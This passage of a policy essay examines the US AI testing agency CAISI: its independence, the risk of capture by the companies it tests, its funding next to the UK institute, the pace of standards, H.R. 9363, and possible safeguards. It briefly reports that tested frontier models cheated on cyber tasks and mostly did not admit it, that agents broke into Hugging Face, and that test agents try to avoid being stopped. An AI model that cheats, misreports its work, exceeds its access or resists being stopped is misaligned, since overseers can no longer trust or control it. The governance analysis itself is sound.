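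The argument is also weaker for a referee than for a tester. Elected officials can sensibly decide how much risk the public should accept and write that limit into a rule for every developer. But under Liccardo's plan, somebody would then have to decide whether a particular company's model had earned protection from lawsuits. An administration feuding with that company would be tempted to refuse, and a company with friends in the White House might hope for approval. A referee would need independence similar to that of judges and tax inspectors, who apply general rules to particular people without taking orders about each case.

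### Capture by the companies

Distance from politicians would not protect the agency from the industry. Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees instead of the public, and it doesn't require bribery. Suppose a lax ruling is worth $40 million a year to one developer and costs ten million other people $5 each. The public loses $50 million, more than the developer gains, but the developer will send lawyers to every meeting and nobody else will take a day off work to save $5.

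CAISI's independence is vulnerable in several ways. It sees unreleased models only with the developers' consent, and a harsh finding could lead them to withdraw access. Its experts tend to come from the same few companies, and many can expect to go back. Since 2025, its mandate has been to serve as "industry's primary point of contact" in the government. *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (Oduro, 2025) contrasts this with the AI Safety Institute's earlier aim of also working with academics and civil society. At the institute's first workshop, Oduro had asked that every working group consider problems such as discrimination. The group on society and technology later became one on safety and security.

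OpenAI lobbied in 2026 for CAISI to keep its power and get more resources. A developer can benefit from a competent tester whose findings customers believe, so this lobbying doesn't prove capture. OpenAI may also have preferred CAISI to the security agencies, which might be more willing to delay a release. Still, an agency will find it harder to disappoint the companies it tests if they are its main defenders.

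Capture can also produce rules that are too strict, if they hurt competitors of the companies that influence the agency. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, called OpenAI and Anthropic a "duopoly" and argued that restrictions on Chinese models would mainly serve them, according to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*. A referee could give large developers a similar advantage by ruling that the best practice is to be able to shut down every copy of a model, which a developer that publishes its weights can't do. The requirement might prevent serious harm or might only remove cheap competition, so the agency would have to publish evidence that it prevents serious harm.

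NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an independent, industry-led body modelled on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers. Such a body could pay well, and a president would find it harder to remove its staff. But it would also put the industry formally in charge, so it would need a public agency above it that could reject its rules.

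Some remedies for capture make recruitment harder. Kratsios wants experts to serve "tours of duty" at CAISI, which implies that they will later leave, and a long ban on returning to industry would deter many of them. A narrower rule would bar employees from taking part in any ruling on a former employer or on a developer with which they are negotiating for a job. That rule would have let Burns run CAISI while a deputy handled Anthropic's models. Excluding everyone who has worked at Anthropic avoids one conflict of interest but shuts out many of the people who know how frontier models work.

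### CAISI and the British institute

Congress gave CAISI $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. CAISI also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, which brings this year's total to about $15 million. The Associated Press puts the UK AI Security Institute's budget at about eight times CAISI's allocation. Transformer, which includes the loan in CAISI's funding, puts it at almost six times. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

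| | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Money this year | About $15 million | About $80–90 million |
| Staff | Less than a third of the UK number | More than three times CAISI's |
| Regulatory powers over developers | None | None |
| Results on particular models | Publication halted in June 2026 | Published in July 2026 |

Neither institute has regulatory powers, so both depend on developers for access to unreleased models. CAISI's 2025 mandate requires it to arrange this through voluntary agreements, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand*. The British institute seems to get more out of its access. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have reported some privately, perhaps because they were classified, but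 neither outsiders nor a Congress deciding whether to increase its funding can give it credit for work they can't see.

Independence doesn't explain the difference in influence, because the British institute is very close to its government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with the national cybersecurity agency. Its interim director was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. So moving CAISI's leaders closer to the White House could increase their influence, as supporters of the move hope. The British example gives less support to the secrecy, since the institute has kept publishing.

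One of its published tests shows why a referee needs skill. In July it reported how five frontier models behaved in cyber tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) says that all five cheated and most didn't admit it when asked. An agency that marked only the final answers would have counted some of the cheating as success. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that the same problem can arise in a task as simple as booking a flight. The booking can be correct even though the agent made a serious mistake along the way, so a tester has to examine every step.

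CAISI has able people, including Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, but it may not have enough of them. At the $3 million per audit assumed earlier, repeating two audits a year would take $6 million, or 40% of CAISI's current funding. The rest would have to cover all its other work, including testing Chinese models and writing guidance. Kratsios told Congress that CAISI could use more resources because the experts it needs could easily earn more in the private sector. More money alone would not make developers respect its findings. Transformer's main complaint is that nobody in the government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI.

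### Months between models, years for a standard

ISO/IEC 42001 took at least 39 months to go from proposal to publication. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra by November, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #195*. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November too. A developer that released a new flagship model every three months would release 13 in those 39 months.

The comparison is a little unfair, because each new model needs its own ruling, while a management standard can stay the same. Suppose a model remains its developer's best for 12 weeks and a thorough test takes six. If the agency gets the model on release day, its verdict will be useful for only six of those weeks. If it gets the model 30 days earlier, the verdict will arrive 12 days after release and be useful for more than ten weeks. Early access may therefore do more for speed than any change to how standards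 are written.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded from METR's evaluations of public models that the capabilities relevant to speeding up AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). An agency might therefore have to start replacing a good test as soon as it had finished it.

An agency can save time by publishing interim guidance while a standards body works on the lasting text. NIST and its partners published their ten practices for controlling agents in October, about three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. China's labelling guide served as interim guidance for the 18 months before the mandatory standard. But temporary advice written by a few officials could become permanent because nobody replaces it. If the guidance expired after six months or a year, the agency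 would have to defend it again in light of the evidence gathered since.

Scheduled revision suits the tests. If CAISI changed its tests every March and September, developers would know when to expect new requirements and could plan their spending. But a flaw discovered at a random time would go uncorrected for three months on average, and developers might exploit it. CAISI could allow emergency changes for serious flaws, with each change lapsing at the next scheduled revision unless it survived public comment.

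Keeping the requirement separate from the test would also help. A consensus committee could agree that an operator must be able to stop an agent within a minute, which should remain sensible for years. CAISI could then keep changing the tricks its test agents use to avoid being stopped. This division fits the American preference for consensus standards and uses the slow consensus process only for the part that rarely needs to change. It works less well when people dispute the requirement, as with fairness.

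The White House has shown that government can act within days. In August, five Democratic senators objected that the White House's "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" to restricting models might push customers towards Chinese ones, and they asked for a framework in statute, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. Companies can prepare for a quick decision if they know the test and the deadline, but not if it comes as an unexpected letter from the Commerce Secretary.

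### The AI Security and Innovation Act

Congress has never formally authorised CAISI, so an administration can reorganise it at will. The AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, would write its existing functions into law. Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, argues in MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* that it is unhealthy for each administration to set up a new agency and that the work needs continuity. Kratsios also supports putting CAISI into law.

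Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House Science Committee unanimously advanced the bill on 25 June. The bill provides $20 million a year, only $5 million more than this year's funding. Obernolte thinks CAISI will eventually need about $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount, saying that nobody could yet know the right figure. Transformer reports that another obstacle was a House rule that stops a bill from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee.

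By 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills the committee approved over the summer had reached the House floor. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped to combine them with his other AI legislation for a vote in December. If Congress doesn't pass H.R. 9363 before its term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.

The bill would make CAISI harder to abolish and might help it recruit, since experts are more likely to join an agency that will still exist in three years. It would do much less to prevent a repeat of 2026, when the White House replaced CAISI's director, stopped its reports and made decisions without it. The White House could do all of that even to an agency firmly established in law. According to Transformer, the bill would let CAISI do what it already does, with more stability and a little more money.

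### Which safeguards would have mattered?

A duty to publish would have made the biggest difference. Congress could require CAISI to publish its findings on each model, with reasons, within 60 days of finishing a test. Officials could withhold passages that would help attackers, but they would have to say publicly that they had done so and give the full version to the congressional intelligence committees. NIST approved the random-number generator Dual_EC_DRBG on the National Security Agency's private advice, which supports requiring CAISI to publish other agencies' comments too. Freedom of information law is a weak substitute. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House cyber office declined to hand over key documents on the voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement in September with a non-profit that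 had sued for them.

A fixed term for the director is less dependable. Congress could set a five-year term and allow removal only for misconduct, but the courts might not uphold it. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down similar protection for the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau because one person held so much executive power. A CAISI director who only reported test results would have less power, and so a better claim to protection, than one whose rulings shielded companies from lawsuits.

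Congress could instead require the president to explain a dismissal in advance, as the law does for inspectors general, the officials who investigate waste and abuse inside agencies. In January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them without the required notice. A federal judge later ruled that he had broken the law, but did not reinstate the eight who sued.

A multi-member board with staggered terms would be harder to replace all at once. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes a proposed board to investigate major cyber incidents, including AI attacks. The board would publish its criteria for choosing cases and need a majority vote to open one. No one could be held liable based on its findings, which should make witnesses more open. A referee could copy the published criteria and the voting, but its findings would have to carry legal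 consequences, so developers would be more guarded.

Developers would also need a right of appeal, because the agency will sometimes be wrong. But appeals can cause harmful delays. RCA's lawsuit over colour television held up the CBS system while manufacturers sold more incompatible sets. An AI agency could keep its ruling in force during an appeal and have a separate panel repeat the disputed test within two weeks. It should then combine the old and new results instead of taking the better one. If an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing each test by luck, a developer who needs only one pass in three attempts has a 27% chance of getting it through. Rivals, customers and injured people should be able to appeal too. If only developers could, the agency would hear about mistakes that hurt developers but almost none that favoured them.

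Fees from developers could free the agency from the House's spending ceiling. Five developers could supply the $100 million that Obernolte has in mind by paying $20 million each, or 0.2% of the AI spending of a company that invests $10 billion a year. The agency would then depend less on Congress but more on the industry. Congress could limit its dependence on the industry by making the fee compulsory, fixing it in law and charging it whether or not a model passes. Charging for voluntary tests would be a mistake, because a developer could avoid the fee by declining the test.

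The last choice is where to put the agency. NIST has long worked on measurement and has run open contests, and Kratsios wants CAISI to concentrate on standards, which he considers NIST's strength. But the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with telling a large American company that its model is unsafe. H.R. 9363 would order a study of moving CAISI to another Commerce office or making it a separate agency within the department. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered other departments. The Department of Energy has secure facilities and supercomputers. The Pentagon knows more about military uses of AI, but it also buys AI systems and was in the dispute with Anthropic.

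Moving CAISI out of NIST would make little difference by itself, since the 2026 orders came from above NIST and would have reached a separate Commerce office just as easily. CAISI's location matters more if Congress gives it a referee's powers. NIST works well with companies partly because it doesn't punish them, and engineers may speak less freely to an institute that can also take away their employer's safe harbour. Congress could leave testing at NIST and have a small separate board make the rulings, with a requirement to publish its reasons whenever it departs from the test results.
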